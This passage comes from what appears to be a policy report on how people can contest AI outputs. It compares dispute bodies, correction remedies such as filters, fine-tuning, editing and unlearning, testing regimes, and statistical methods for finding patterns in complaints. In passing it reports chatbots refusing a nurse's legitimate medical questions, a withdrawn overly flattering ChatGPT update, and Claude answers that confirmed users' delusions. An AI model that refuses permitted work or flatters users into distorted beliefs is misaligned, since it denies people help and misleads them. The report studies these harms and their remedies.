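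None of this applies to the accusation in Dana's neighbour's chat, because Article 21 covers online platforms and the EU has designated ChatGPT as a search engine. A similar body for model outputs would need wider jurisdiction. It would have to hear complaints from people who have never used the service, and decide whether a statement is false as well as whether the company followed its own terms.

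A body that handles disputes about AI outputs would also need the power to demand the company's log and to make the company run the question again on the same model version. Social media dispute bodies can often do without these powers. A test that runs five wordings of the question 300 times each needs 1,500 answers, which would cost $15 at one cent an answer. Staff who can design such a test and interpret the results would cost far more.

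Non-binding decisions would be a serious weakness. A developer may have to build a filter or retrain a model to comply, so it has a stronger reason to ignore a recommendation than a platform that can restore a post in seconds. A decision should therefore bind the company unless it goes to court within, say, 30 days. The company could still defend itself, but the claimant would no longer have to sue.

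How the DSA bodies earn fees should also change. Users choose the body and platforms pay it for each case, so a body that often rules for users can expect more cases. Assigning cases at random would remove the incentive to favor users. The number of cases looks manageable. If a company received 100,000 contests a month and 2% went on to an outside body, that body would get 24,000 a year, about as many disputes as Appeals Centre Europe, one of the DSA bodies, already receives.

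### Which outputs each route serves

When a landlord rejects a rental applicant, a regulator can investigate whether the landlord broke the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and a court can award damages for discrimination. Neither is likely to act before someone else moves in. A dispute body that could keep the flat available for a week while someone reread the application would help more.

For false statements, the best route depends on where the complainant lives and whether they are a person or a company. A German can ask for an injunction, while an American may have to prove fault and harm first. Complaining to a regulator is free but has been far too slow for someone falsely accused of murder. Companies can't use the GDPR, because it protects only natural persons. The Munich judges noted that the AI Act offers companies only a complaint to a market surveillance authority.

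DSA-style dispute bodies best suit suspended users, since these bodies already hear social media users' disputes over suspended accounts. A chatbot user can turn to one only if the service counts as an online platform. Going to court over a $20 subscription would make little sense.

People who receive wrong advice can go to court, but usually only after the advice has harmed them. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. People with smaller losses need a cheaper forum. Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online. The tribunal worked well for him because he had lost a definite sum and had a contract with the airline that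 ran the chatbot.

A nurse whose question a chatbot refused has no real way to contest the refusal outside the company. She has lost no money, the chatbot has written nothing false about her, and no law entitles her to an answer. A dispute body could hear her case if the company had to publish its rules on refusals, since a reviewer could then check whether the company had followed them.

None of the three routes helps people who object to the stereotyped crime stories, either. The Munich publishers could sue because the overview named them, but a story about an invented Roma thief names no real person. The GDPR has the same limit, because an invented character has no personal data. A regulator could raise the problem in its talks with a developer, but a Roma association cannot force the regulator to do so.

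## Choosing a remedy and checking that it holds

If the credit bureau finds that the three missed payments aren't Dana's, it deletes them, and lenders who buy her report afterwards see the corrected file. A language model has no such file to correct. Each adjustment in training builds on the ones before it, so the claim that Dana stole from the pharmacy is spread across billions of parameters. Together, they make "stole" a likely word after "Dana lost her job because she".

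Deleting the neighbour's chat would not change them. Making "stole" less likely might not help much either, because the model could write that she "left after stock went missing" instead. The company may not find a false document to remove from the training data. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection regulator, CNIL, explains that a model can generate a statement about someone from correlations in other data, without having memorised it.

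### What Canadian regulators found at OpenAI

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes in detail how OpenAI handles correction requests. The office published it on 6 May with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The investigators tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, interviewed OpenAI employees and read the company's submissions.

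Someone who wants a correction writes to OpenAI through its privacy portal or by email, explaining the error and linking to the chats. The company then takes up to five steps:

1. It checks that the information is about the person asking.
2. It questions the model to see whether the statement appears.
3. It weighs the case, including whether the person is a public figure and whether others share the name.
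4. If the statement is false, it may try to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples.
5. If that doesn't work, it puts verified details, such as the person's name, on a blocklist. One filter checks users' prompts and another checks the answers, so ChatGPT neither responds to questions about the name nor displays it.

All four offices found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced about them. The largest gap is in the identity check. OpenAI neither corrects nor blocks information that it can't tie to the requester alone, which is often hard to do with a common name. The company gave the investigators no figures on how often this happens. The second step could also fail Dana, because a few test questions can easily miss an accusation that the model rarely produces.

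The offices also criticised how OpenAI gave people access to their data. Users could download their own records, but some files took technical skill to open, and the download did not show which third parties had received the information. OpenAI disclosed personal information from its training data only when it could link it to one person, for example through an email address or phone number. Otherwise, it told people only whether their name appeared in the data. OpenAI said that the data is not indexed by person and that each search takes a lot of labour and computing power.

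Canadian privacy law has no explicit right to deletion, but people can withdraw their consent, and a company with no other legal basis for keeping their information should then delete it. OpenAI told the investigators that it cannot feasibly remove one person's information from a trained model. Instead, it blocks the information in ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of future training. It may refuse to do this for public figures, whom it generally identifies by checking whether they have a Wikipedia page. The investigators did not get enough evidence to judge whether this process is effective or appropriate.

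OpenAI disputed the findings but described several newer measures. A tool now masks private individuals' names and contact details in training data. After a correction request, OpenAI can steer ChatGPT towards searching the web when someone asks about that person. It can also block one detail about a public figure without blocking the rest of the answer. That is a real improvement on 2024, when OpenAI told Max Schrems that it could hide his wrong date of birth only by blocking everything about him. But OpenAI described this targeted blocking only for public figures, and Dana needs it at least as much as they do.

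The federal office classed the complaint as "well-founded and conditionally resolved". It read the federal statute flexibly, balancing privacy against businesses' need to use personal information, and accepted that nobody can guarantee that a false statement will never return. In its view, masking, searching and blocking together give people an adequate mechanism. OpenAI has also retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, promised more readable data exports within six months, and agreed to report quarterly until it meets its commitments.

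Much of that conclusion depends on OpenAI's own account. The investigators ran their tests between November 2023 and May 2024, before the newer measures existed, and they relied on the company for the claim that searching solves the accuracy problem.

Alberta and British Columbia left the complaint unresolved because of how OpenAI had trained its models, not because of its correction tools. Federal law allows implied consent, and the federal office decided that people now expect developers to train on public web pages, as long as safeguards greatly reduce the risk. The two provincial laws are stricter. Without express consent, a company generally has to show that people voluntarily gave it their information for that purpose, or that it notified them and gave them a reasonable chance to decline. OpenAI had shown neither for the people whose details it scraped from websites, and later safeguards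 could not make up for the missing consent. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, Quebec's regulator considered the complaint conditionally resolved on individual rights but unresolved on consent.

A person who wins a correction can still have a valid complaint about the training. If a developer collected Dana's data unlawfully, blocking the accusation against her would not make that collection lawful.

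### Supplying sources and filtering answers

The quickest remedies leave the model unchanged. When ChatGPT searches the web, for example, the service adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model predicts each word from that text as well as from its training. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that when GPT-5-Thinking, a model from 2025, wrote biographies of notable people, 3.7% of its factual claims were wrong without web access and 1.0% with it.

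Because Dana is not a notable person, a search may find nothing about her, or may find the woman of the same name who did steal. The Canadian regulators also noted that ChatGPT does not search every time, and that GPT-4 with search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it. A company could instead store a short verified note about Dana and add it to the model's input whenever someone asks about her. The note should give the true reason she left the pharmacy and not mention theft, because mentioning it might introduce the accusation to people who had never heard it.

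Sometimes the false statement comes from a document that a deployer has attached to the model, such as an article in a newspaper's archive. In that case, the document itself can be corrected, and CNIL advises people to find out who controls it before they complain.

An output filter that looks for Dana's name misses "the pharmacist who used to live at number 14", and one that looks for the disputed sentence misses paraphrases. Blocking her name near any word for stealing would catch more paraphrases, but would also block a report that she had caught a shoplifter. CNIL prefers general rules against generating personal data to a list of people who have complained, partly because changes in a model's answers could reveal who is on the list. But a general rule works only if the software recognises names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that language models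 miss some names that could also refer to something else, so a woman called Florence might get less protection than Dana.

Regulators disagree about whether filters are enough. The UK regulator, the ICO, warns in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* that they may not be, because the data stays in the model. It also says developers sent it no clear, verifiable evidence of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights. CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, if the company shows that people can't get around them. Privacy International, in *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*, calls filters inherently unreliable and argues that companies should not distribute models until they can uphold people's rights.

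Dana mainly needs people to stop reading the accusation, and a filter that reliably blocked it would give her most of what she wants. The ICO's objection is much stronger when people other than the developer run the model. Apertus, for instance, is a Swiss model that anyone can download. According to its use policy, quoted in a forum post titled *Apertus*, the developer will provide a regularly updated file of hash values (short codes computed from the information to remove) and strongly advises users to apply it every six months. The model's page, *Apertus 70B 2509*, states that no such filter is available yet, and even when one is, the developer can't make anyone install it.

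### When a company blocks a whole name

Late in 2024, ChatGPT users found that the name "David Mayer" ended their conversations with an error message. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database traced this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the answer before it reached the user. The filter also blocked the names of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT had linked Turley to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened.

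Hood and Turley had reason to want protection, but other people shared the blocked names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that the Mayer block may have concerned a theatre historian who had been confused with someone else on terrorist watch lists. Every other David Mayer was unable to use ChatGPT for any task that involved his name, such as improving a CV. Deccan Herald reports that the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, whose name was also on the list, had never asked for a block. OpenAI would not discuss individual cases, so none of these people could find out why it had blocked their names or how to challenge the decision.

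OpenAI soon lifted the block on Mayer. Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT then said the name could refer to several people and asked for more context. Asking for context is a much better remedy for a common name, because users can still ask about everyone who shares it. An error message could even hurt Dana, because an employer who sees the chatbot stop at her name may suspect she has something to hide.

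The block also applied only to the ChatGPT apps. Willison pointed out in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that it did not affect the API, so other companies' products could still generate whatever the filter was meant to stop.

### Changing the model itself

To fine-tune a model for Dana, engineers would write questions about her with accurate answers and train the model on them for a few more rounds, which makes the accurate answers more likely. But the model may answer accurately only when questions are worded like those in the training examples, or it may start giving Dana's details for other women with similar names. Fine-tuning works better for general behaviour, such as how to respond when someone wants to stop taking a medicine, because engineers can write thousands of varied examples.

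Model editing is more precise in theory. Engineers look for the part of the network that links a name to a fact and change only that. Suppose a layer of the network represents Dana's name as a list of numbers $k$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W$, and the result, $Wk$, pushes the model towards "thief". The engineers choose a result $v$ that pushes it towards "pharmacist" and replace the matrix with

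$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Now $W'k = v$, as intended. But for any other name $k'$, the result changes by $(v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}k'}{k^{\top}k}$. If the fraction is 0.6 for a woman with a similar name, her result shifts by 60% of Dana's correction. Methods used in practice add terms that limit this spillover but don't eliminate it. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) warns of incomplete removal and damage to unrelated abilities, and calls for more safeguards before anyone uses editing to make models forget.

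Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report for European regulators, describes exact and approximate methods. The best-known exact method, SISA, splits the training data into shards and trains on each one separately. To remove a page about Dana, the developer retrains only the shard that contains it. With 20 equal shards, that is 5% of the work of full retraining. But if 30 people made requests and each person's data sat in a random shard, the developer would have to retrain about 79% of the shards on average. Grouping the data that people are most likely to want removed would reduce this. The developer has to set up SISA before training, so it can't repair a model that was trained without it.

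Approximate methods work with a finished model and cost less. Some train it further on the unwanted data to make it "forget" them. *UCD* (2025) leaves the main model unchanged and uses two smaller ones, only one of which was trained on the unwanted material. As the main model generates text, the software compares the smaller models' predictions and lowers the probability of words to which the one trained on that material gives a higher probability than the other does.

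Approximate unlearning is hard to verify. One common test uses an attack that tries to detect whether particular data were in the training set. Testers take a success rate near 50%, which is no better than guessing, as proof of deletion. Shrishak objects that a well-built model resists this attack even without unlearning, so passing the test proves little. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reaches an equally sceptical conclusion. Unlearning can also do harm. Someone who compares a model's answers before and after unlearning may work out whose data the company deleted, and accuracy tends to fall most for minority groups, which have less data to begin with.

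Researchers are working on some of these problems. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) addresses exact deletion in models with billions of parameters, and *FIT to Forget* (2026) deals with removal requests that keep arriving. But unlearning can only remove what a model learned from its training data, and nobody had ever written that Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered his sons. OpenAI could at most have removed the true details about his home town and family. That would have made the story harder to connect with him but might not have stopped the model from inventing crimes.

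Full retraining has the same limit, although CNIL considers it the most effective way to correct or erase data that a model has learned. CNIL lets companies weigh the cost, so a developer may in principle refuse to retrain a large model when a celebrity asks to be erased from it. But a company whose insurance model reveals the settlement of someone's claim must in principle offer a solution. The GDPR's deadline also leaves little time for retraining, so CNIL suggests filtering the model's answers until the next training run.

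This is the most sensible sequence for Dana too. The company should filter the accusation at once, supply a reliable source if one exists, and exclude any false material it finds from the next model's training data. The filter should stay in place until the new model passes a test with the filter turned off. Editing and unlearning are still too hard to verify to be used as the only remedy.

### Remedies outside the model

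The rejected rental applicant needs a fresh decision made without the ranking, because correcting the model doesn't give her a flat. If another tenant has already signed the lease, the landlord could offer her his next vacancy or pay the cost of her longer search.

People who relied on a false output should also hear that it was wrong. The credit bureau has to send corrections to recent lenders if Dana asks, and CNIL points to a similar duty in Article 19 of the GDPR, which requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It's unclear whether a chatbot user counts as such a recipient. But the company could easily attach a correction to the neighbour's saved chat, and the neighbour would see it the next time they opened the chat. The company already knows which chat Dana complained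 about, so it would not have to search anyone else's. Dana should decide whether the company sends the correction, because it could remind a neighbour of a story they never believed and had forgotten.

An apology from a person is worth more than one from a chatbot. Dana can show an employer a signed letter stating that the accusation was false and that the company has no evidence for it. Companies' lawyers may worry that apologising admits liability. British Columbia's Apology Act prevents courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault, and other legislatures could do the same for apologies for AI outputs.

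A wrongly suspended user should get back the account, the saved chats and the subscription fees for the time they were suspended. The company should also clear the violation from its records, or an automated system may count it against the user later. Payment matters most when the harm can't be reversed, as for the man who stopped taking his medication. Courts can award damages for serious injuries, but a company could refund small losses itself, such as Jake Moffatt's fare, without making people sue.

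Withdrawing a whole version of a model is the most drastic remedy. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only after newer models had replaced them. Withdrawing a current model over one false statement would deprive millions of people of a useful service, so this remedy suits dangerous faults that affect many users and that the developer can't fix any other way. For models that people have downloaded, CNIL suggests contracts that require users to run an up-to-date version.

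### Which remedy suits which output

| Output | Do at once | Fix for the future | For harm already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's ranking | Decide again without it | Correct the facts and change or drop the ranking | Next vacancy, or payment |
| False statement about Dana | Filter the claim, not the name | Supply sources and clean the next model's training data | Correction in the neighbour's chat and a signed letter |
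| Account suspension | Restore the account and chats | Clear the violation from the records | Refund |
| Refusal to answer | Answer the question | Rewrite the rule or adjust the filter | Usually nothing |
| Wrong medical advice | Warn the user and give the correct advice | Fine-tune on many similar questions | Payment for injury |
| Stereotyped crime stories | Nothing useful for a single story | Fine-tune or retrain | Public account of what the developer changed |

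A person may need remedies from all three columns. If the company only filters the accusation against Dana, for example, the neighbour still believes it. The company should have to explain why it chose a weaker remedy when a stronger one was available, so that Dana can contest the choice.

### Testing whether a remedy has worked

Companies have trouble deleting data even from ordinary databases. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and the board that coordinates them published the results (EDPB, 2026). CADE Project's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure* lists recurring problems, including weak internal procedures, poor information for people who request erasure, and difficulties with backup copies. A company that says it has corrected a language model should therefore have to prove it.

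CNIL recommends that developers keep a list of carefully chosen prompts for checking whether a model has retained someone's data, and suggests that the person can supply prompts too. For a false accusation, a full test needs to vary several things:

- **Wording.** Some of the questions should be paraphrases that the company's engineers have never seen. Otherwise the engineers could train the model to pass on the listed questions alone.
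- **Language.** *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a newer version of the Swiss model, describes tests for invented lawsuits and false biographies of private people. The model mostly refused to answer or added disclaimers, but results varied widely between languages and names. In a separate test, it consistently warned users about harmful health advice except in the one language with little training text. Dana's test should cover the languages that people around her speak.
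- **Search.** A correction that depends on web pages may disappear when the chatbot answers without searching, so the reviewer should test with search on and off.
- **Product.** The reviewer should run the questions in the app and through the API, since a filter may work in only one of them.

Suppose the reviewer tests each product with five wordings in three languages, with search on and off, which makes 30 combinations. If the accusation appears in none of 300 runs of a combination, its rate there is probably below 1%. Testing one product this way takes 9,000 answers, which would cost $90 at one cent each. The reviewer should also run the same questions before the fix, because a clean result is weak evidence that the fix worked if the accusation rarely appeared before it.

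The developer can also measure the probabilities that its model assigns to words, which outsiders usually can't see. *What Should LLMs Forget?* uses such probabilities to measure which facts 15 models associate with a person. A developer could use this method to check whether the link between Dana and theft has weakened, even if the word never appears in a sample. The study used only English prompts, so the developer would have to extend the method to other languages.

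A remedy can fail by blocking too much. The reviewer should therefore ask the chatbot about some other people with Dana's name and about true, harmless facts in her life, and count how many answers the filter removes. If the chatbot can no longer help one of those people write a CV, the company should narrow the filter.

The company also has to repeat the test after every model update, since a new model may bring the accusation back. For a company with 20,000 corrections in force, repeating the full test would cost $1.8 million per update. Running each combination ten times would cut this to $60,000 and would still probably detect an accusation that appeared in 1% of answers overall. The company could then run the full test wherever the short one found a problem. Providers sometimes change models without announcing it, so the company should also run the short test on a fixed schedule.

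Dana should receive the results in writing, with the date, the model version and the number of times the accusation appeared. If the accusation returns, the company should reopen her case without waiting for her to find another neighbour with a screenshot, and it should put the filter back while it investigates.

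## Finding patterns in many contests

Dana's contest ends once the company has stopped its chatbot from calling her a thief. But suppose the model often confuses people with offenders who share their names. If nobody noticed that these errors had one cause, the company could uphold 400 contests like hers and fix each answer separately, and the model would still produce the same kind of error about other people.

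Some contests also cannot be judged in isolation. A rental applicant who suspects that a model ranked her lower because of her surname can point only to her own result. If 60 applicants with similar surnames contest their rankings, a reviewer can compare those rankings.

### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning from such cases together by collecting many people's reports about one system to evaluate it and trigger action. This requires a system to evaluate, such as ChatGPT or a bank's lending software, and an affected population, which can include people who never used the system. It also requires an administrator to run the process. A developer that acts as administrator knows when it changed the model and can fix what it finds, but it can also ignore the results. A regulator or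 charity is more independent, but it sees little beyond the reports and can't change the model.

The process has three parts. People report specific experiences with the system, the administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and certain results lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version of the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists what the designers of a reporting system must decide beforehand: which events to report, what information to give about them, who must report and who may, and who receives the results.

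The closest precedent is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), an American database of suspected side effects. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and don't treat a single report as proof. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. This can help the customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came out of patterns in the complaints, even though academics have found worrying patterns. A right to contest AI outputs could easily end up the same way, with companies answering thousands of complaints but not changing the model.

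No scheme of this kind is known to be in mainstream use for AI. Social media sometimes serves the same purpose informally, as when users' posts led OpenAI to withdraw an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, but faults that make a funny or shocking post get more attention there.

Several existing practices look similar, including the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 of the database's incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about them is unavoidable. The entries concern many systems, so counting them reveals little about how any one model behaves. Flaw disclosure programmes, such as bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding faults, each concern one system, but engineers usually fix the faults one at a time.

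A developer can also analyse all its chats, including those of users who would never file a report. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that produces general summaries of how people use Claude while hiding private details. But a chat rarely shows what happened afterwards, such as whether a landlord turned an applicant down.

Contests have an advantage over all these sources because a reviewer has examined each case. The administrator should record whether each contest succeeded. It should also keep rejected contests in the data, because reviewers who share a blind spot will repeatedly reject the same kind of valid complaint.

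### Testing one group's share of the reports

Suppose a company collects contests over medical questions that its chatbot refused to answer. People who write in Polish make up 10% of its users but file 22 of the first 100 contests. The model may be refusing questions in Polish more often, or the difference may be due to chance.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a test for such cases. For each group $G$, it compares the group's known share of the population, $\mu_G^0$, with its share of the reports, $\mu_G$:

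$$H_0: \mu_G \le \beta\mu_G^0 \qquad\qquad H_1: \mu_G > \beta\mu_G^0$$

The factor $\beta$ sets how much overrepresentation the administrator will tolerate. With $\beta = 1$, the null hypothesis $H_0$ is that Polish users file no more than 10% of the contests in the long run.

The company will want to check the data often, since the chatbot may be refusing people answers they need. But an ordinary test at the 5% level keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% only if the company checks once. If it checks ten times as the reports come in, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%, and if it never stops checking, it will eventually get one.

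One of the methods in the paper avoids this by treating evidence as the winnings from a series of bets against $H_0$. The company starts with an imaginary \$1. Before each report it chooses a stake $\lambda_t$, and its money then changes to

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left(1 + \lambda_t(x_t - \beta\mu_G^0)\right),$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. If $H_0$ is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most one in 20, however long the betting continues. A company that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can therefore check after every report and raise the alarm when it reaches \$20.

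In the simplest version, the company decides in advance that a 20% share would worry it and stakes accordingly. Each Polish contest then multiplies its money by 0.20/0.10, or 2, and each other contest multiplies it by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. After 22 Polish contests and 78 others it has

$$2^{22} \times \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{78} \approx 429.$$

This figure is also a likelihood ratio. The reports are 429 times as likely if the true share is 20% as if it is 10%. The company must set the 20% before it sees the data, or it could choose the bet to suit the result. Dai and colleagues instead adjust the stake after each report, using only the reports that have already arrived.

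The ratio of 429 is well above the threshold of 20, which is enough if the company was testing only Polish. If it was testing 50 languages at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 92%. The standard solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. This raises the threshold to 50/0.05, or 1,000, so 429 is no longer enough. A company that noticed the Polish contests first and then tested only that language would also need the higher threshold, because it would have picked the most striking of the 50. If Polish users kept filing about 22% of the contests, it would take fewer than 20 more contests for the ratio to pass 1,000.

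### When a group simply reports more

Passing the threshold shows that Polish users file too many contests for chance to be a good explanation. It doesn't show that the chatbot refuses them more often. Suppose a Polish consumer association has urged its members to contest every refusal, so that their reporting rate (the share of people harmed by a system who report it) is twice that of other users. If the chatbot treats everyone alike, the expected Polish share is

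$$\frac{0.1 \times 2}{0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 18\%.$$

The excess nearly disappears when the expected share is 18%, since chance alone would then produce 22 or more Polish contests out of 100 about one time in five.

Dai and colleagues deal with this by stating the assumption openly. If the group files at most $b$ times as many reports per harmful event as the population does on average, and it is overrepresented among the reports by a factor of at least $\beta$, then it suffers harm at least $\beta/b$ times as often as average. In the Polish case the observed factor is 2.2 and $b$ is about 1.8, which implies roughly 20% more refusals than average, too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 100 reports. Repeating the test with higher values of $\beta$ is statistically valid, so the company can find out how large the difference in reporting could be before its conclusion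 no longer holds.

They also derive a minimum for the share of the group that suffered harm:

$$\text{IR}_G \ge \frac{\beta - \gamma_F}{\gamma_T - \gamma_F}$$

Here $\gamma_T$ is the rate at which harmed members of the group file reports and $\gamma_F$ is the rate at which unharmed members do, each divided by the share of the whole population that files a report. If $\beta$ is 1.5, $\gamma_T$ is 2 and $\gamma_F$ is 1, at least half the group suffered harm. A company can't work out these rates from reports alone, but it could bring $\gamma_F$ close to zero by testing only the contests its reviewers had upheld, if the reviewers were accurate.

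The population share can also be a problem. The company should use the Polish share of medical questions, not of all users, because Polish users may ask more medical questions. Languages are easy to count, but a chatbot company usually doesn't know its users' ethnicity, and asking for it would create a new privacy risk. The test doesn't suit false statements like the one about Dana, because nobody knows how many people a model has described.

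Groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest that the same test could find a faulty batch of a medicine, and a developer could use it to find a faulty version of a model. For example, one version might answer 10% of medical questions but draw 22% of the contests. The developer knows the 10% exactly, and if it assigns users to versions at random, their willingness to report shouldn't differ much between versions. This is probably the best use of the test for general-purpose models.

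### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

COVID-19 vaccines slightly raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. Dai and colleagues took the myocarditis reports in VAERS in the order they arrived and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, accepting a 10% risk of a false alarm. With $\beta = 2$, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Even with $\beta = 3$, it flagged the young men by 5 April. The studies that established which group was most at risk came later and used much more data.

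The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. In early 2021, someone would have had to pick it out from many possible side effects, and testing all of them would have raised the threshold for flagging any one.

The mortgage test, which was harder, used data on 183,000 applicants whom three large American lenders had refused in 2019, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. They had no system for reporting harm, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting and ran each 100 times with the reports in random order. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm. Relative risk is the flagged group's actual rate of harm compared with the average for all applicants.

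| Who reports | Reports needed, $\beta = 1.2$ | Relative risk | Reports needed, $\beta = 1.8$ | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The alarms pointed to groups that really fared worse, even when most reports came from people with weak finances. A fast alarm can be misleading, though. With $\beta = 1.6$ and the least favourable reporting pattern, a test that relies on a large-sample approximation needed only 271 reports to raise an alarm, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

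Making the standard stricter by raising $\beta$ from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by between 11 and 26, and in one run where mostly healthy applicants reported, 40,000 reports were not enough. When two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, the test also tends to detect the larger one first, so a Roma association could wait a long time for an alarm that a national majority would get in weeks.

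The simulation also made reporting depend only on people's finances. As the Medicare appeals showed, real groups also differ in time, money and confidence, and a group that rarely complains may never trigger an alarm. Even a correct alarm is only a reason to investigate. Lenders consider more than debt and income, so the figures don't prove that any particular refusal was discriminatory.

### Sorting contests written in free text

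Users can describe the same problem in very different words. When a model refuses medical questions, one user writes "it won't tell me the dose" and another writes "useless for nurses". Contests like these have to be identified as related before they can be counted, and this can be done by coding or clustering. Coding means giving each contest one or more labels from a list. In clustering, which starts without a list, software turns each text into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups texts with similar embeddings. A person or a language model then names the groups.

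Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, clustered doctors' comments about software that drafts notes of medical appointments. Doctors at a large American hospital system had commented on 467 of 50,123 appointments. The first attempt left 148 comments in a miscellaneous group that clearly included safety problems. The researchers then removed 77 comments on matters such as formatting and clustered the rest again, which better separated the types of error. The largest cluster, with 72 comments, concerned wrong drug names, doses and instructions.

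Clusters of contests can reflect who submits them as much as what goes wrong. One doctor wrote 151 of the comments, while 415 of the 470 doctors wrote none. A cluster of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come mainly from a single specialist. The faults may be real, but the cluster doesn't show that the software is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. An administrator should therefore count the people contesting as well as the contests. The basic form of the sequential test also treats reports as independent, but 151 comments from one doctor are not independent of each other.

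A language model can categorise contests much faster than people can, but small labelling errors can reverse a conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from published social science and compared 2,361 statistical conclusions with the results from the original labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real difference than by finding a false one. These errors were most common near the threshold for statistical significance. The models tested are now old, but the study found that even very accurate ones could lead to wrong conclusions.

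For example, suppose the classifier misses seven of the 22 Polish contests, because it handles Polish less well, and four of the 78 others. It has labelled 89 of the 100 contests correctly, but the company now sees 15 Polish contests out of 89, and the likelihood ratio falls from 429 to about 5.

A company could also do this on purpose. Baumann and colleagues could hide 98.1% of the real differences by choosing among models and slightly different instructions. The company should therefore publish its coding instructions before it sees the results, and people should code a random sample in every language. In the study, using 100 human labels alone cut false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. But small samples miss real differences, and about 20% of conclusions were wrong even with 1,000 human labels.

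A fixed list of labels also can't include a problem nobody expected. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Their software finds categories in the posts and raises an alert when a category grows or when the categories no longer describe new posts well. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy began to rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The method could have detected the rise by 29 October, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. But when it used categories from the first 16 weeks of posts, it never raised an alert, because those categories fit later posts about therapy too poorly.

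An administrator should therefore rebuild its categories when they stop fitting. The method rebuilt them only three times in the study, so this need not take much work. However, the researchers chose to monitor therapy with hindsight, and someone in 2024 would have had to pick it from 64 categories.

### What contests cannot show

People don't contest a harm they haven't noticed. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* gives the example of customers who pay more than others for the same service and have no way to know it. People may even like a chatbot's harmful answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million randomly chosen Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In about 0.076% of them, Claude's answers had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion about government surveillance. In separate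 data from users' ratings, conversations with at least a moderate potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on complaints to find harmful answers would have judged these to be better than average.

Random audits can find such harms because they include people who are content. They have to be large, because a sample of 1,000 conversations would have only about a 53% chance of containing even one of these severe cases, and finding 100 would take about 130,000 conversations. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, while people check a sample of its labels. When Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier with human raters, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of the human ratings on a four-step scale. A letting agency's auditor should draw past applications at random, including those from people who never complained.

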